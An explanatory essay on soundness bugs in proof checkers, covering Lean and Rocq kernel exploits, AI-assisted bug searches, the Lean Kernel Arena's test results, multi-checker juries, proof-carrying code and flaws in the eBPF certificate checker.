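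Nobody is known to have derived `False` from Adjedj's case, and the Arena lets checkers accept or reject it. Change #14582, in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026), nevertheless makes the kernel reject every such declaration. The elaborator already enforced this rule.

### Names reserved for the kernel

The kernel has to name the copies it makes. A discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) gives the example `_nested.All_1`, for a copy of a type called `All`. The kernel's code relied on incoming declarations not using names of this form, but it did not check for them. The elaborator would not normally generate such a name, but a metaprogram can give a type any name.

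The Lean Language Reference classes this as a soundness bug, caused by a clash with the kernel's internal construction for nested types. The danger probably arises in the last step, when the kernel replaces the copies with the original types. If the sender's own type has the same name as a copy, the kernel may fail to distinguish them, and so check a declaration about one type but store a declaration about the other. Change #14616 makes the kernel reject names that contain `_nested`.

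The nearest match in LangSec's list of errors is the overloaded field. A name in Lean normally identified something the sender had declared, but names of one form also identified the kernel's own temporary types.

According to the release notes, this bug did not affect users of Comparator. Other checkers may still have a similar bug. The Lean Kernel Arena's "nested-name-capture" test appears to cover the same kind of clash in exported text. In late November 2026, three of the 36 checkers and variants accepted the test's invalid proof.

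### Two spellings of Prop

The other bug that worked through Comparator, #14613, involves how Lean separates propositions from data. Lean sorts types into numbered universes. Universe 0, called `Prop`, contains the propositions. Ordinary data types such as `Bool`, whose members are `true` and `false`, belong to universe 1.

Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Suppose one proof of a proposition contained the value `true`, another contained `false`, and a projection could read the value. Since the proofs are equal, the projection would have to give equal results, so `true` would equal `false`, and `False` would follow. The kernel therefore refuses to project data out of anything that belongs to `Prop`.

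To apply this rule, the kernel has to recognize `Prop`, which can be written in more than one way. Lean computes the universe of a "for all" statement with a function called `imax`, which returns 0 if its second argument is 0, and otherwise the larger of the two arguments. This is how a "for all" statement about data can still be a proposition. It also makes universe `imax 1 0` equal to universe 0, which is `Prop`.

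The exploit in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-imax-prop"* declares a type in universe `imax 1 0` and gives it a Boolean field. It then defines a second name for the same type, with the universe written as `Prop`. Under the second name, the kernel applies the rule that all proofs of a proposition are equal. Under the first, it lets a projection read the field, because it checks only whether the universe is literally written as 0 and so does not recognize the type as a proposition. Together, these two behaviors let the file prove `true` = `false`. The file is 321 lines and uses no axioms.

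The code relied on any universe equal to `Prop` already being written as `Prop`. Web software has made the same mistake with file paths, where a filter that looks for one spelling of a forbidden folder misses the others. The fix makes the kernel detect any universe expression that may become `Prop` after simplification.

### When "no" also means "unable to tell"

Even with the spelling fixed, the kernel could fail to recognize a proposition. The function `is_prop` decides whether a term's type counts as a proposition for the projection rule. It works out which universe the type belongs to and simplifies the expression for that universe. The result can be `Prop`, another universe, or an expression that the kernel can't simplify further, which leaves the universe undetermined. Until version 4.34.0, `is_prop` returned "false" in this last case, as it did for ordinary data, and the kernel allowed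 the projection.

The code assumed that any type reaching this test would have a recognizable universe. An attacker could break the assumption because the kernel's equality test is not transitive.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* builds three Boolean expressions such that the kernel can match *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, but not *a* with *c*, and uses them in two statements. P states that *a* = *b*, and Q states that *a* = *c*. The kernel considers P and Q the same statement because they differ only in *b* and *c*. The exploit continues in four steps:

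1. The sender declares a type called `Owner`, which takes a proof of P and has a Boolean field. Its universe is an expression that simplifies to `Prop` only if the kernel can match the two sides of the equation that the proof establishes.
2. For a proof of P, the two sides are *a* and *b*. The kernel matches them and accepts `Owner` as a family of propositions.
3. The sender supplies a proof of Q instead, which the kernel permits because it considers P and Q the same. The two sides are now *a* and *c*, which the kernel cannot match, so it cannot simplify the universe to `Prop`.
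4. The function `is_prop` returns "false", and the projection reads the Boolean field of something that the kernel has already accepted as a proposition.

As before, two members of `Owner` that contain different Booleans are equal because they are proofs, so reading the Boolean from each gives `true` = `false`.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported this bug and also produced a version that contains no projection, so a stricter test on projections would not have stopped it. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"*, which OpenAI's internal models generated, the field holds a type instead of a Boolean. The sender gets it back out through the type's recursor, after going through proofs that an ordering has no endless descending chains. Lean lets recursors build data from proofs of that kind. The result is a member of the empty type, which is a contradiction.

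Change #14807 stops both versions. When `is_prop` can't find a universe, it now rejects the term with an error instead of returning "false". The developers had to make the same repair again in #14843 because another file had its own copy of the old check. Momot and colleagues' warning about scattered checks applies here, even though `is_prop` has nothing to do with parsing.

### A cache that depended on earlier comparisons

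Selsam's models also found a bug in how the kernel recorded equalities. To avoid repeating comparisons, the kernel used a union-find structure, which sorts items into groups. When it found two terms equal, it merged their groups and could then treat any two members of a group as equal.

This is safe only if the test behind it is transitive, and the kernel's test is not. If the kernel had already matched *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, it could find *a* and *c* in the same group and accept an equality that its test would have rejected. The result also depended on hash codes, because the kernel compared the hash codes of two terms first and looked at the groups only if the codes matched.

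The answer "equal" from the groups was correct, since *a* and *c* are equal under Lean's rules. The problem was that the same comparison returned "equal" at one time and "not equal" at another, while the code assumed that the result depended only on the two terms.

The exploit in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* makes the kernel change its result partway through generating a recursor, when it identifies which of a constructor's arguments belong to the type being defined. A recursor has a type, which lists the arguments it expects, and computation rules, which govern how it evaluates. The kernel produces these in separate passes and has to identify the arguments in each pass, because each one comes with an induction hypothesis. In the induction principle for numbers, this hypothesis is the assumption that the claim already holds for the previous number.

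The sender defines a constructor with an argument whose type simplifies to the new type only if the kernel accepts that *a* equals *c*. During the first pass, the hash codes match, so the kernel finds *a* and *c* in the same group and treats the argument as belonging to the new type. It then produces a recursor that expects four arguments at this point, including an induction hypothesis. During the second pass, the codes differ, so the comparison fails and the kernel writes a rule that supplies only three arguments. When the recursor runs, the next argument takes the place of the missing hypothesis, so an expression that the kernel had accepted as a proposition evaluates to `Bool`. Since `Bool` has two different members and all proofs of a proposition are equal, `False` follows.

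To arrange the collisions, the sender has to predict how the kernel will name its temporary variables. The hash codes match when the variables are numbered 3 and 9, as in the kernel's first pass, but not when the number is 14, as in the second. Of the published Lean exploits that leave memory intact, this one comes closest to Dullien's account of programming a weird machine, because its author had to treat the kernel's undocumented internal numbering as part of the instruction set. The universe exploit, by contrast, uses only documented features.

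A third exploit combines both of Selsam's discoveries. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, a hash collision makes the kernel accept a type as a proposition while checking one declaration. When the kernel checks a later declaration, there is no collision, so it can't find the type's universe, and `is_prop` returns "false".

Exporting the declarations and replaying them did not help, because the affected kernels generated the same broken recursor again. The bug was present in version 4.33.0, released on August 10 with twelve kernel fixes and hardening changes. Change #14806 replaced the groups with a plain cache that stores only the exact pairs of terms the kernel compared. By then, an OpenAI agent had built two different exploits from the issue. The Lean Language Reference reports that nanoda and a new checker, lean-inductive-models, caught both.

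In the same release, change #14808 also makes the kernel type-check every recursor it generates. The kernel tests whether each computation rule produces a result of the type that the recursor is supposed to return. Testing only whether each rule has some valid type would have missed the broken one, because a four-argument function applied to three arguments is still a valid term, a function of the remaining argument. The new check would catch this kind of mismatch whatever its cause, so it may prove more useful than the repair to the cache.

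### A termination check in Rocq

Rocq's kernel accepts recursive functions directly, so it has to check that they terminate. Lean's kernel doesn't need this check because the elaborator translates recursive functions into recursors before the kernel receives them. Without the check, someone could define a number in Rocq as its own successor, which would prove `False` because no number equals its own successor.

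The guard checker enforces termination by requiring each recursive call to use a structurally smaller argument. For a function on natural numbers, a call on *n* may lead to a call on *n* − 1 but not to another call on *n*. Helper functions make this harder to check. If the main function passes *n* − 1 to a helper, and the helper calls the main function with the value it received, the guard checker has to determine whether that value has changed. It can skip this work for uniform parameters, Rocq's term for parameters that stay the same in every recursive call.

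The guard checker looked for uniform parameters by examining only the calls that a function makes to itself, as if a parameter could change only in those calls. Red Hat (2026) describes what happened when two helpers called each other but never themselves. The guard checker had no calls to examine, so it treated every parameter as uniform. For example, the main function could start on 5 and pass 4 to the first helper. The first helper could add one and pass 5 to the second, which could then call the main function on 5 again. The guard checker would still treat the value as 4 and accept the call.

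VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* credits the discovery to Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard, who had written the advisory about Lean. The fault affected versions from 8.20 until 9.2.0 fixed it.

The two also found an older gap, which according to VulnCheck affected every version before 9.2.0. A recursive function could pass itself to a second recursive function, which then called it on a value that was not smaller. The guard checker expanded non-recursive functions and caught such calls in them, but it did not follow calls through recursive ones. A sender could use this to define a type equal to its own negation and so prove `False`.

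Both Rocq bugs resemble the Lean bug with phantom parameters. In each case, the checker examined only the part of the definition where problems usually occur. A grammar would not have rejected any of these definitions, because they were syntactically correct.

### What AI searches found from March to September

In March 2026, Stérin tested how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could find soundness bugs in several proof checkers. He gave the model about 72 hours of compute and some tips from experts.

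| Checker | Proofs of `False` |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| nanoda (Lean) | 2 |
| lean4lean (Lean) | 1 |
| Official Lean kernel | 0 |

The number of successful exploits depends partly on how much each checker has to do, and Rocq's guard checker alone provided more places to search. It also depends on where the model and the experts chose to spend their time. The count therefore doesn't establish that the official Lean kernel was the most robust of the four.

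Searches with newer models soon found bugs, so the earlier count of zero no longer held. Hulin found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lean Language Reference dates its fix to July 22, three days before Kumar published his proof. OpenAI's internal models then found the three bugs that Selsam reported, including the reference-count overflow in Lean's runtime, and Lean 4.34.0 listed the fixes in September.

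Most of these flaws were probably in the kernel when Stérin ran his experiment. The Arena also runs version 4.28.0 of the official kernel, which predates the April 14 point release and accepts the invalid proofs for the phantom parameter, the misspelled `Prop`, the `is_prop` fault and the equality cache. The zero result in March therefore reflects the limits of that search more than the soundness of the kernel.

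It is harder to tell how much of the change is due to better models. According to de Moura's postmortem, Breitner suspected that models strong enough to find the Collatz bug had recently become available. This is plausible, and the hash collisions in Selsam's exploits required detailed knowledge of the kernel's internals. But the later searches differed in other ways too. People can learn where to look from each published bug, and three of the summer's fixes concerned nested types. Running Opus 4.6 and a newer model on the same kernel, with the same tips and amount of compute, would separate the two explanations, but nobody has published such a comparison.

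By late November, version 4.35.0 of the official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena. Developers can download these tests and run them before a release, so a perfect score mainly shows that known bugs have not returned. De Moura predicted, "This is going to keep happening," in a comment that Brossard quotes.

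## When two checkers read the same proof differently

If soundness bugs keep turning up in Lean's kernel, an obvious precaution is to run every proof through a second checker that someone else wrote. This is compatible with the LangSec principle that two programs reading the same input are a potential vulnerability, despite the apparent conflict, because the principle concerns a different arrangement of programs.

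A parser differential occurs when two programs interpret the same input differently. Suppose the owner of `evil.example` asks a certificate authority to certify a website name made up of `bank.example`, a zero byte, and `.evil.example`. An authority that reads the whole string finds a name under `evil.example`, confirms that the applicant owns that domain, and signs. But C uses a zero byte to mark the end of a string, so a browser written in C may stop reading there and treat the certificate as the bank's, even though neither program has crashed or corrupted its memory.

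Sassaman and colleagues say such programs use "mutually intelligible dialects" of one language. The programs interpret all input from honest users in the same way, so the differences go unnoticed until an attacker looks for them.

### Pipelines and juries

The certificate authority and the browser form a pipeline, in which one program checks the input and another acts on it. Any disagreement is dangerous because the second program may act on something the first never approved. In a jury, several programs check the same input, and the user accepts it only if all of them do. Disagreement is useful here because when one checker has a bug and accepts a false proof, a rejection from another checker is the only warning the user gets.

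Applying this distinction to proof checking is an inference, but it fits what each side has written. Sassaman and colleagues' model is a pipeline in which a sender encodes a message and a receiver decodes it, and an attack becomes possible when the decoded message differs from the original. The second kernel that Lean's developers recommend acts as a jury member, because it repeats the first kernel's work and passes nothing on.

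### When the printed theorem is not the one proved

In some pipelines, the kernel checks a term, a printer turns the theorem's statement into text, and a person decides from the text what the kernel has accepted. *Pollack-inconsistency* (Wiedijk, 2012) examines how this last step can fail. Ken Kubota, who wrote the proof checker R0, summarized the central idea on a mailing list, saying that a system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly parse the formulas it printed itself.

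Suppose a prover accepts any string as the name of a constant. A sender defines a constant named `1 + 1`, gives it the value 3, and correctly proves that it equals 3. The printer then displays `1 + 1 = 3`. If a user pastes this line back into the prover, the parser reads `1 + 1` as a sum instead of a name, which makes the statement false. Checking the proof with a second kernel would not help, because the first kernel made no mistake.

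Wiedijk tested the printers and parsers of HOL Light, Isabelle and other systems. Mark Adams, who wrote the checker HOL Zero, later proposed a further requirement called faithfulness, because a prover can print a statement wrongly and still parse it back to the original. A prover that prints "true" as "false" and also reads "false" as "true" is Pollack-consistent, but its output misleads readers. Kubota points out that both Wiedijk and Adams took the role of a malicious user. He considers immunity against such a user desirable, but probably achievable only in less interactive checkers such as HOL Zero and R0.

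Lean is at the interactive end of this range. Comparator compares terms with the user's challenge file, so the user doesn't have to trust text that Lean printed from a stranger's proof.

### A second kernel for Lean

The main independent checker for Lean is Bailey's nanoda. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, it checks Mathlib in 16.0 minutes of processor time, about half what the official kernel needs, and uses 40% less memory. Bailey attributed the speed mostly to nanoda's single purpose, which allows simpler data structures.

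He also mentioned that nanoda numbers temporary variables by how deeply they are nested, while the official kernel gives each one a unique identifier. This may matter for security as well as speed. The exploit against the official kernel's equality cache relied on hash collisions that occur only with particular variable numbers, and nanoda rejected the exploit.

Nanoda has had soundness bugs too. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, a results page for an experimental fork, describes two invalid proofs that nanoda once accepted. One of them relies on an error in how nanoda compared universe levels. A level plus one is never less than or equal to the level itself, but when the level was an `imax` expression, nanoda compared only the arguments of `imax` and ignored the "plus one". A sender could use this to move any type down a universe, and then convert a proof of `True` into a proof of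 `False`.

The other proof exploits redundant information in the export format. An exported inductive type comes with the computation rules for its recursor, although a checker can work these out from the type. Nanoda was supposed to derive the rules and compare them with the ones in the file, but it compared the rules in the file with themselves, so they always matched. The invalid proof gives the natural numbers a recursor that returns the answer for zero whatever the number is. Nanoda's built-in arithmetic still calculated correctly with specific numerals, and the proof derives `False` from the conflict between that arithmetic and the recursor.

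When a file includes a field that a checker could also derive, two checkers can interpret the file differently, because one may use the stated version and the other the derived one. LangSec's preference for minimal formats suggests leaving such fields out. Checkers can also ignore them. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a newer checker that derives the recursor rules instead of trusting the file.

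The Arena has also exposed a parser differential in the strict sense. The export format's specification requires only that the numbers identifying parts of a term be integers, but Lean's exporter always assigns them in order without gaps. Two valid test files skip a number or use the numbers out of order. The official kernel accepts both files, but the nanoda fork's parser stopped with an error on both. In a jury, such a difference can cause a valid proof to be rejected, but it does not let a false one through.

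### Scores and unsettled cases

Joachim Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026, and by late February it had five checkers. In late November, its results page listed 36 entries, including checkers written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. The test suite had 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 tests with no expected result. The arena ranks checkers by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, then by speed. Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof.

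A checker can reject an invalid proof without finding the error. The Arena's connection to nanoda reports every failure, including a crash, as a rejection. In an earlier round, the nanoda fork received full marks for rejecting all 49 invalid proofs, but the error message for one of them reports a missing field in the first line of the file. The program had stopped before it reached the proof, so this test did not exercise its kernel.

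The 30 tests without an expected result stem from a disagreement in the Arena's first days. Nanoda had failed one test because it accepted a "theorem" whose statement was not a proposition. James Hanson asked whether this mattered, since a kernel treats theorems and definitions in almost the same way. Breitner agreed that nobody could use it to prove `False`. But checkers had little specification to rely on besides the official kernel, so it seemed best for them to agree even on cosmetic points. Bailey added the missing check within the hour.

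In February, Breitner asked whether the specification for other checkers was simply the official kernel, "including all possible incompletenesses". The Arena now does not treat the kernel as the specification, at least for corner cases that have no known effect on soundness and rarely come up in practice. It shows each checker's results on tests of these cases but does not score them.

The official kernel and nanoda differ on five of the 30 tests. Nanoda alone accepts two tests that depend on simplifying universe levels, as well as Adjedj's nested type with a changing parameter. The official kernel alone accepts two tests that project data out of a type that might or might not be a proposition. A user who requires both checkers to accept will have all five rejected. In general, each checker added to such a requirement can shrink the set of valid proofs that pass. This matters little in practice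 for Lean at present, since both checkers accept all of Mathlib.

### One file, two bugs

Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture is the best-known false proof to pass two Lean checkers. Paulson wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, "Somehow, Nanoda didn't detect the error either." Brossard concluded that independent rechecking had not been enough against this flaw. The two checkers had different bugs, though both descriptions could suggest that they had the same one.

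The extracts that skybrian posted from de Moura's postmortem explain how the file worked. The official kernel never checked the argument supplied for a phantom parameter. Bailey's checker, nanoda, did check it, but the version in question did not verify the structure name in a projection, so it accepted a term that takes a field from the wrong kind of record. Kumar's proof put such a term in the argument that the official kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

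To attack two checkers with one file, a sender needs a single declaration that gets past both. If the file instead contains a separate exploit for each checker, each will reject the exploit meant for the other. Finding a single declaration was relatively easy in Kumar's case because the official kernel's bug placed no restriction on the hidden term, so a sender could choose one that also got past nanoda. A bug that requires precise hash collisions would leave a sender much less choice.

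A parser differential could remove this obstacle. Lean's export format uses JSON, and when an object contains the same key twice, some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. If two Lean checkers differed in this way, a sender could write a file in which each checker found only the exploit that worked on that checker. Kumar's file did not need this trick, but because it is possible, LangSec's principle matters for juries too. The checkers in a jury should read a file identically and check it by methods that are as different as possible.

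De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the attack needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both checkers. The Lean Language Reference gives the same advice. Current versions matter because attackers can learn from a published fix for one checker how to get past any outdated copy of it. They then only have to find a bug in the other checker that the same declaration can trigger.

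### How much a second checker adds

The benefit of a second checker depends on how often the two fail on the same proof. Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives a million false proofs and each checker wrongly accepts one in a thousand. A single checker would accept 1,000 of them. If a second checker fails independently of the first, it catches all but about one of those.

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures come from faults that all the checkers share. The 100 false proofs that exploit these faults pass every checker. The first checker's other 900 failures are independent of the second's, and on average fewer than one of those 900 false proofs also passes the second checker.

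| Checkers that must accept | False proofs accepted if failures are independent | False proofs accepted if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two | 1 | 101 |
| Three | 0.001 | 100 |

When the checkers share faults, the second still removes about 90% of the errors, but the third removes almost none. Making each checker more reliable wouldn't help much either, unless it reduced their shared faults.

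The illustration suits an automated search that hits bugs by chance. It understates the risk from a deliberate attacker, who chooses which proofs to send. Once someone finds a fault that both checkers share, every false proof that uses it will pass both.

One such fault has already occurred. Lean had a test that treated "unable to tell" as "not a proposition", which its developers repaired in change #14807. The Lean Language Reference reports that nanoda had accepted the same false proof as Lean. Unlike Kumar's file, this proof did not need a separate bug for each checker, and before the fix, running the latest versions of both would not have stopped it.

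The release notes allow a rough comparison for five faults in the official kernel or its runtime, all fixed in the summer of 2026. Nanoda shared only the `is_prop` fault. It did not share the unchecked phantom parameters, the second spelling of `Prop`, the order-dependent equality cache or the overflowing reference count. For the second spelling of `Prop`, this follows from the Lean Language Reference, which says that the bugs affecting Comparator do so only if users don't also run a checker like nanoda. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they are enough to rule out complete independence and to show that a second checker would have stopped most of that summer's known attacks.

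### Many kernels or many copies

De Moura expects AI systems to keep finding soundness bugs, so he argues for more kernels rather than relying on a single one as the only defense. With each additional implementation, an attacker must find another bug that works in the same declaration as the others. After the Collatz case, Lean's developers promised to invest in more testing and more independent implementations.

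This only helps if the implementations really differ. The Arena's page for lean4lean, *Checker "lean4lean"*, warns that the program derives directly from the official kernel and is "not really an independent implementation". It inherited the bug with phantom parameters, but Lean's developers believe that it escaped the `is_prop` fault, which nanoda shared. A checker's ancestry is therefore an imperfect guide to its bugs. Nobody has explained why nanoda has the same fault. One possible reason is the lack of a specification, which Breitner remarked on, because anyone writing a Lean checker has little except the official kernel to consult about unusual cases.

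The Arena's results are further evidence of shared failures. Nine checkers accepted invalid proofs 29 times, which would be about 0.3 wrong acceptances per test if spread evenly over the 97 tests. But six of the nine accepted the same invalid proof, `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`, whose name indicates that it concerns recursor rules for nested types. The six include two pairs of variants, each pair from a single project, which explains part of the overlap but still leaves four separately named projects with the same mistake. Different programmers evidently make the same errors in the code for nested types.

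Writing a checker in another programming language does not make its design independent. The entries con-ron, con-ron-stream, con-agua and con-leche are written in Rust, Lean and assembly language, yet all four gave identical results on the 30 unsettled tests and were the only entries to accept one of those tests. Since any result is permissible on these tests, so many matches suggest a common design. The unscored part of the Arena may be more useful than the ranking to someone choosing a second checker, because two checkers with perfect scores can still be near copies.

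A copy in another language can still protect against low-level faults such as memory corruption. One Arena test comes from a bug in the official kernel, whose code relied on always being able to replace a constant with its definition. When a proof gave the constant the wrong number of universe parameters, the replacement failed and the kernel corrupted its memory. A Rust program with the same flaw would more likely stop with an error, which a jury counts as a rejection.

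## Proof-carrying code, from hidden computations to forged certificates

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) details a method for computers that receive programs from strangers. Each program arrives with a proof that it is safe, and the receiving computer, or host, checks the proof before running the program. A Lean checker that accepts a false proof leaves someone with a false theorem, but a bug in the host's checker can let an unsafe program run and give its sender control of the host.

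### How a program carries its proof

The host publishes a safety policy, which states what programs may do and what they can rely on when they start. Suppose the policy guarantees that register 0, one of the processor's storage cells, will hold the address of a pair of integers. The sender's program loads both integers, adds them and returns the sum.

A tool called a verification-condition generator works backward through the program and turns it into a single logical formula. Each load adds a requirement that its address be readable, and the return adds a requirement that the result be an integer. For this program, the formula means that whenever register 0 points to a pair of integers, that address and the next one are readable and the sum of their contents is an integer. The sender proves this with the host's typing rules, one of which is that both addresses of a pair are readable. If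 the program also loaded a third address, the formula would require that address to be readable too, and no rule would let the sender prove that it is.

The host runs the generator itself, so the sender can't swap in an easier formula. The host then checks the proof with a type checker for LF, a small language for describing logics and their proofs. According to Necula, a naive LF checker fits in a couple of pages of code. The program then runs at full speed with no further checks. Necula and Peter Lee had tried this in 1996 with packet filters, which decide which network packets an application receives. Their hand-optimized filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones for BPF, which interpreted each filter inside the operating system and checked its memory accesses as it ran.

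### A false rule in the trusted part

The LF checker is only a small part of what the host has to trust. Appel (2001) asked in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* who would verify the verifier. In Cedilla Systems' version, the generator alone was 23,000 lines of C, and a bug in it would make the code producer prove, and the host check, the wrong formula. The host also had to trust the typing rules. People had proved such rules correct on paper, but sometimes only for simplified versions.

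Appel removed both from the trusted part. His version starts from higher-order logic, a few axioms of arithmetic and a description of each machine instruction. An addition, for instance, changes one register and leaves the other registers and memory unchanged. A load has a next state only if its address is readable, so an unsafe load leaves the machine stuck. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. The sender has to prove from the axioms that the program is safe, and the rule about pairs becomes a lemma that needs its own proof.

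Within a year, *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure*, the slides for League's thesis defense at Yale (League, 2002), gave an example of a trusted rule that was false. The rule was an axiom in Special J, a Java compiler that was part of Cedilla's system. Every Java object refers to a table of its methods. To turn an object *x* into text, the compiled program finds the right method in *x*'s table and calls it on *x*. Special J's axiom also let the program call *x*'s method on another object, *y*, that had the same declared class. But *x* and *y* can belong to different subclasses, which store different things at the same position in the object. If *x*'s method expects the address of an array there and *y* holds an ordinary integer, the method uses the integer as an address and writes to it, so the sender of the code can choose where in memory to write by choosing the integer.

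League reported that this axiom had gone undetected for more than three years. A proof that used it followed the official rules, so even a flawless checker would have accepted it. Wu, Appel and Stump (2003), in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, cite the error and count about 26,000 trusted lines in the older kind of system. Only around 700 of those lines were typing axioms, so line count is a poor guide to where the dangerous mistake will be.

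The foundational approach would have caught the axiom, because nobody could have proved it as a lemma. The host must still get the specification right. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, the definitions needed to state that a program is safe take up 1,865 lines, more than the rest of the trusted code, and over half of those lines describe what Sparc processor instructions do. According to Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, a history of the project, the researchers had all the pieces of a complete system by 2005. They responded to requests for a proof that the proof checker was sound by making it as small and simple as possible.

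### Hidden computations in a proved program

In *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, a LangSec workshop paper, Vanegue (2014) argues that a safety proof establishes certain facts at certain points in a program but leaves open what else the program computes. An attacker can use that freedom to run computations that nobody specified.

He calls the underlying problem program proof aliasing. SP(Π, Inv, Post) means that program Π satisfies the conditions Inv while it runs and the condition Post when it ends. Two programs Π and Π′ are aliased if SP(Π, Inv, Post) holds exactly when SP(Π′, Inv, Post) does. The host then can't use the proof to determine which of the two it has received.

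Necula's rules make this easy to reproduce, although this example is in neither paper. For an addition, the generator takes the formula for the remaining instructions and replaces the destination register with the sum. If the formula does not mention that register, it stays the same. Someone can therefore insert pointless additions into the program that sums a pair, and the original proof still works unchanged. An inserted load would change the formula by adding the condition that its address be readable. Infinite loops can also pass the check, because Necula's theorem guarantees the final condition only if the program finishes, though the packet filters avoided this problem by forbidding backward jumps.

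None of this contradicts Necula's promise. He called programs with proofs tamper-proof in the sense that the host either detects a change or is not harmed by it, as the safety policy defines harm. Pointless additions do no harm in that sense, and they matter only if the host cares about something the policy omits, such as running time. Vanegue is mainly, and rightly, disputing the belief that a safety proof also guarantees integrity, meaning that the host runs the intended program and nothing more.

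Vanegue's ideal system would have exactly one program *p* for which SP(*p*, Inv, Post) holds. A looser version would let programs differ in their register names. He concedes that two programs with identical behavior would then need different proofs, so a compiler could not optimize a program without invalidating its proof. A policy that only one program can satisfy also has to describe that program completely, so a host with such a policy would hardly need to get the program from an outside source.

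Vanegue looks to linear logic for a more practical system. Ordinary logic lets a proof use an assumption many times or not at all, while linear logic requires the proof to use it exactly once. If each access to a register or memory cell used up a permission, an extra computation would need a permission that the proof did not provide. But many legitimate programs store a result and use it repeatedly, which Vanegue acknowledges is hard to accommodate. He knew of no complete theory or implementation of linear proof-carrying code. For now, he recommends adding cryptographic signatures. These establish that the program is the one its producer signed, but according to League's slides, a signature confirms who produced the code, not whether it is safe.

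Vanegue also describes a "weird control-flow graph", which contains a program's normal paths plus others that run through fragments of its instruction blocks. This resembles return-oriented programming and is a different problem from aliasing. Appel's definition of safety covers every state the program can reach, so a path that breaks the policy can exist only if the model of the machine is wrong or incomplete. As a possible example of such a gap, Vanegue notes that the memory model of CompCert, a verified C compiler, did not support fields of arbitrary bit length, so it could not represent a program that converts between 31-bit and 32-bit values.

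In both cases, the weird machine is in the program that the proof is about. Vanegue writes that the problem arises "even though PCC employs a sound proof system", and that it does not depend on the algorithm that verifies the proof, so his paper is not evidence that proof checkers contain weird machines. The closest parallel in Lean is a correct proof of a theorem whose statement is weaker than the reader thinks.

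### Certificates for the Linux kernel

In November 2026, exploitable faults came to light in the checker for eBPF, the successor to BPF. eBPF lets people load small programs into the Linux kernel, the privileged core of the operating system (unrelated to a proof kernel). Before loading a program, Linux runs this checker, called the verifier, which tracks the range of values each register can hold and rejects any program that might access memory it shouldn't.

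*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up *n* bytes, and the second starts where the first ends and may use the remaining 800 − *n*. The verifier calculates that the second record's starting position and length are each between 0 and 800, but it does not track that the two add up to 800. It therefore calculates that the record could end at byte 1,600.

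Hao Sun and Zhendong Su's eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), presented in 2025, gives such programs another way to be accepted. Let *P* be what the verifier has established when it gets stuck, here that *n* is between 0 and 800, and let *C* be the condition it could not establish, that the second record ends by byte 800. The kernel builds the formula *P* ∧ ¬*C*, which describes a run in which the access is out of bounds. The automated solver cvc5, running outside the kernel, tries to prove that no values satisfy the formula. If it succeeds, it produces a certificate, which a checker inside the kernel examines. Nobody has to trust the solver, and the sender may supply any certificate.

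A certificate is a flat array of 32-bit words. The first part is a pool of terms, such as 800 − *n*. Each term has a one-word header with its operator, number of operands and bit width, followed by the positions of its operands in the pool. The second part is a list of proof steps. Each step specifies a rule, the earlier steps it relies on, and any parameters. The last step must be a contradiction.

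Of the 50 rules, 42 are structural, such as the rule that if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c* then *a* = *c*. Seven others make the checker compute something, such as the simplified form of a sum. The last, REWRITE, looks up an identity in a table. The certificate for the buffer example has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. It establishes that the second record starts at *n*, that *n* + (800 − *n*) = 800, and that the end of the record therefore cannot exceed 800, which contradicts the formula.

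By LangSec's standards this is a good input format, though Cai and colleagues do not discuss LangSec. It carries no executable code, the sender cannot define functions for the checker to run, and each step can cite only earlier steps. The Princeton researchers had similar reasons for sending proofs as a ready-made graph, so the checker in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* needed no parser. BCF's checker, about 5,000 lines of C, had 13 bugs.

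### What the 13 bugs were

The worst bug was easy to exploit. The checker accepted the sender's conclusion without checking it whenever a step used POLY_NORM, the rule for simplifying sums, or entry 0 of the rewrite table, which the format reserves for identities that the table lacks. A sender could use either to assert any equation. Honest certificates routinely used these steps, which made up 7.2% of the steps in BCF's own evaluation programs. In the buffer example, *n* + (800 − *n*) = 800 is a POLY_NORM step, so BCF's checker never verified the equation that makes the program safe.

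Six more bugs were in rules that the checker did apply, but that can produce false results.

| Rule | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites 73 and 74, which compare products | Ignore that a product can overflow | Explained below |
| Rewrite 80, which joins two constants | Computes in 32 bits even when the result is longer | 2^31 followed by eight zero bits becomes 0 |
| ACI_NORM, which reorders operands | Also reorders joined bit strings, where order matters | 256 = 1 |
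| ACI_NORM | Reorders a term that other facts share | "*z* < *y*" turns into "*y* < *z*" |
| Four rules for exclusive or | Ignore every operand after the second | Treat "true xor false xor true", which is false, as "true xor false" |
| EVALUATE, which computes constants | Mishandles shifts by 64 places or more | An 8-bit 1 shifted left by 64 places stays 1 instead of becoming 0 |

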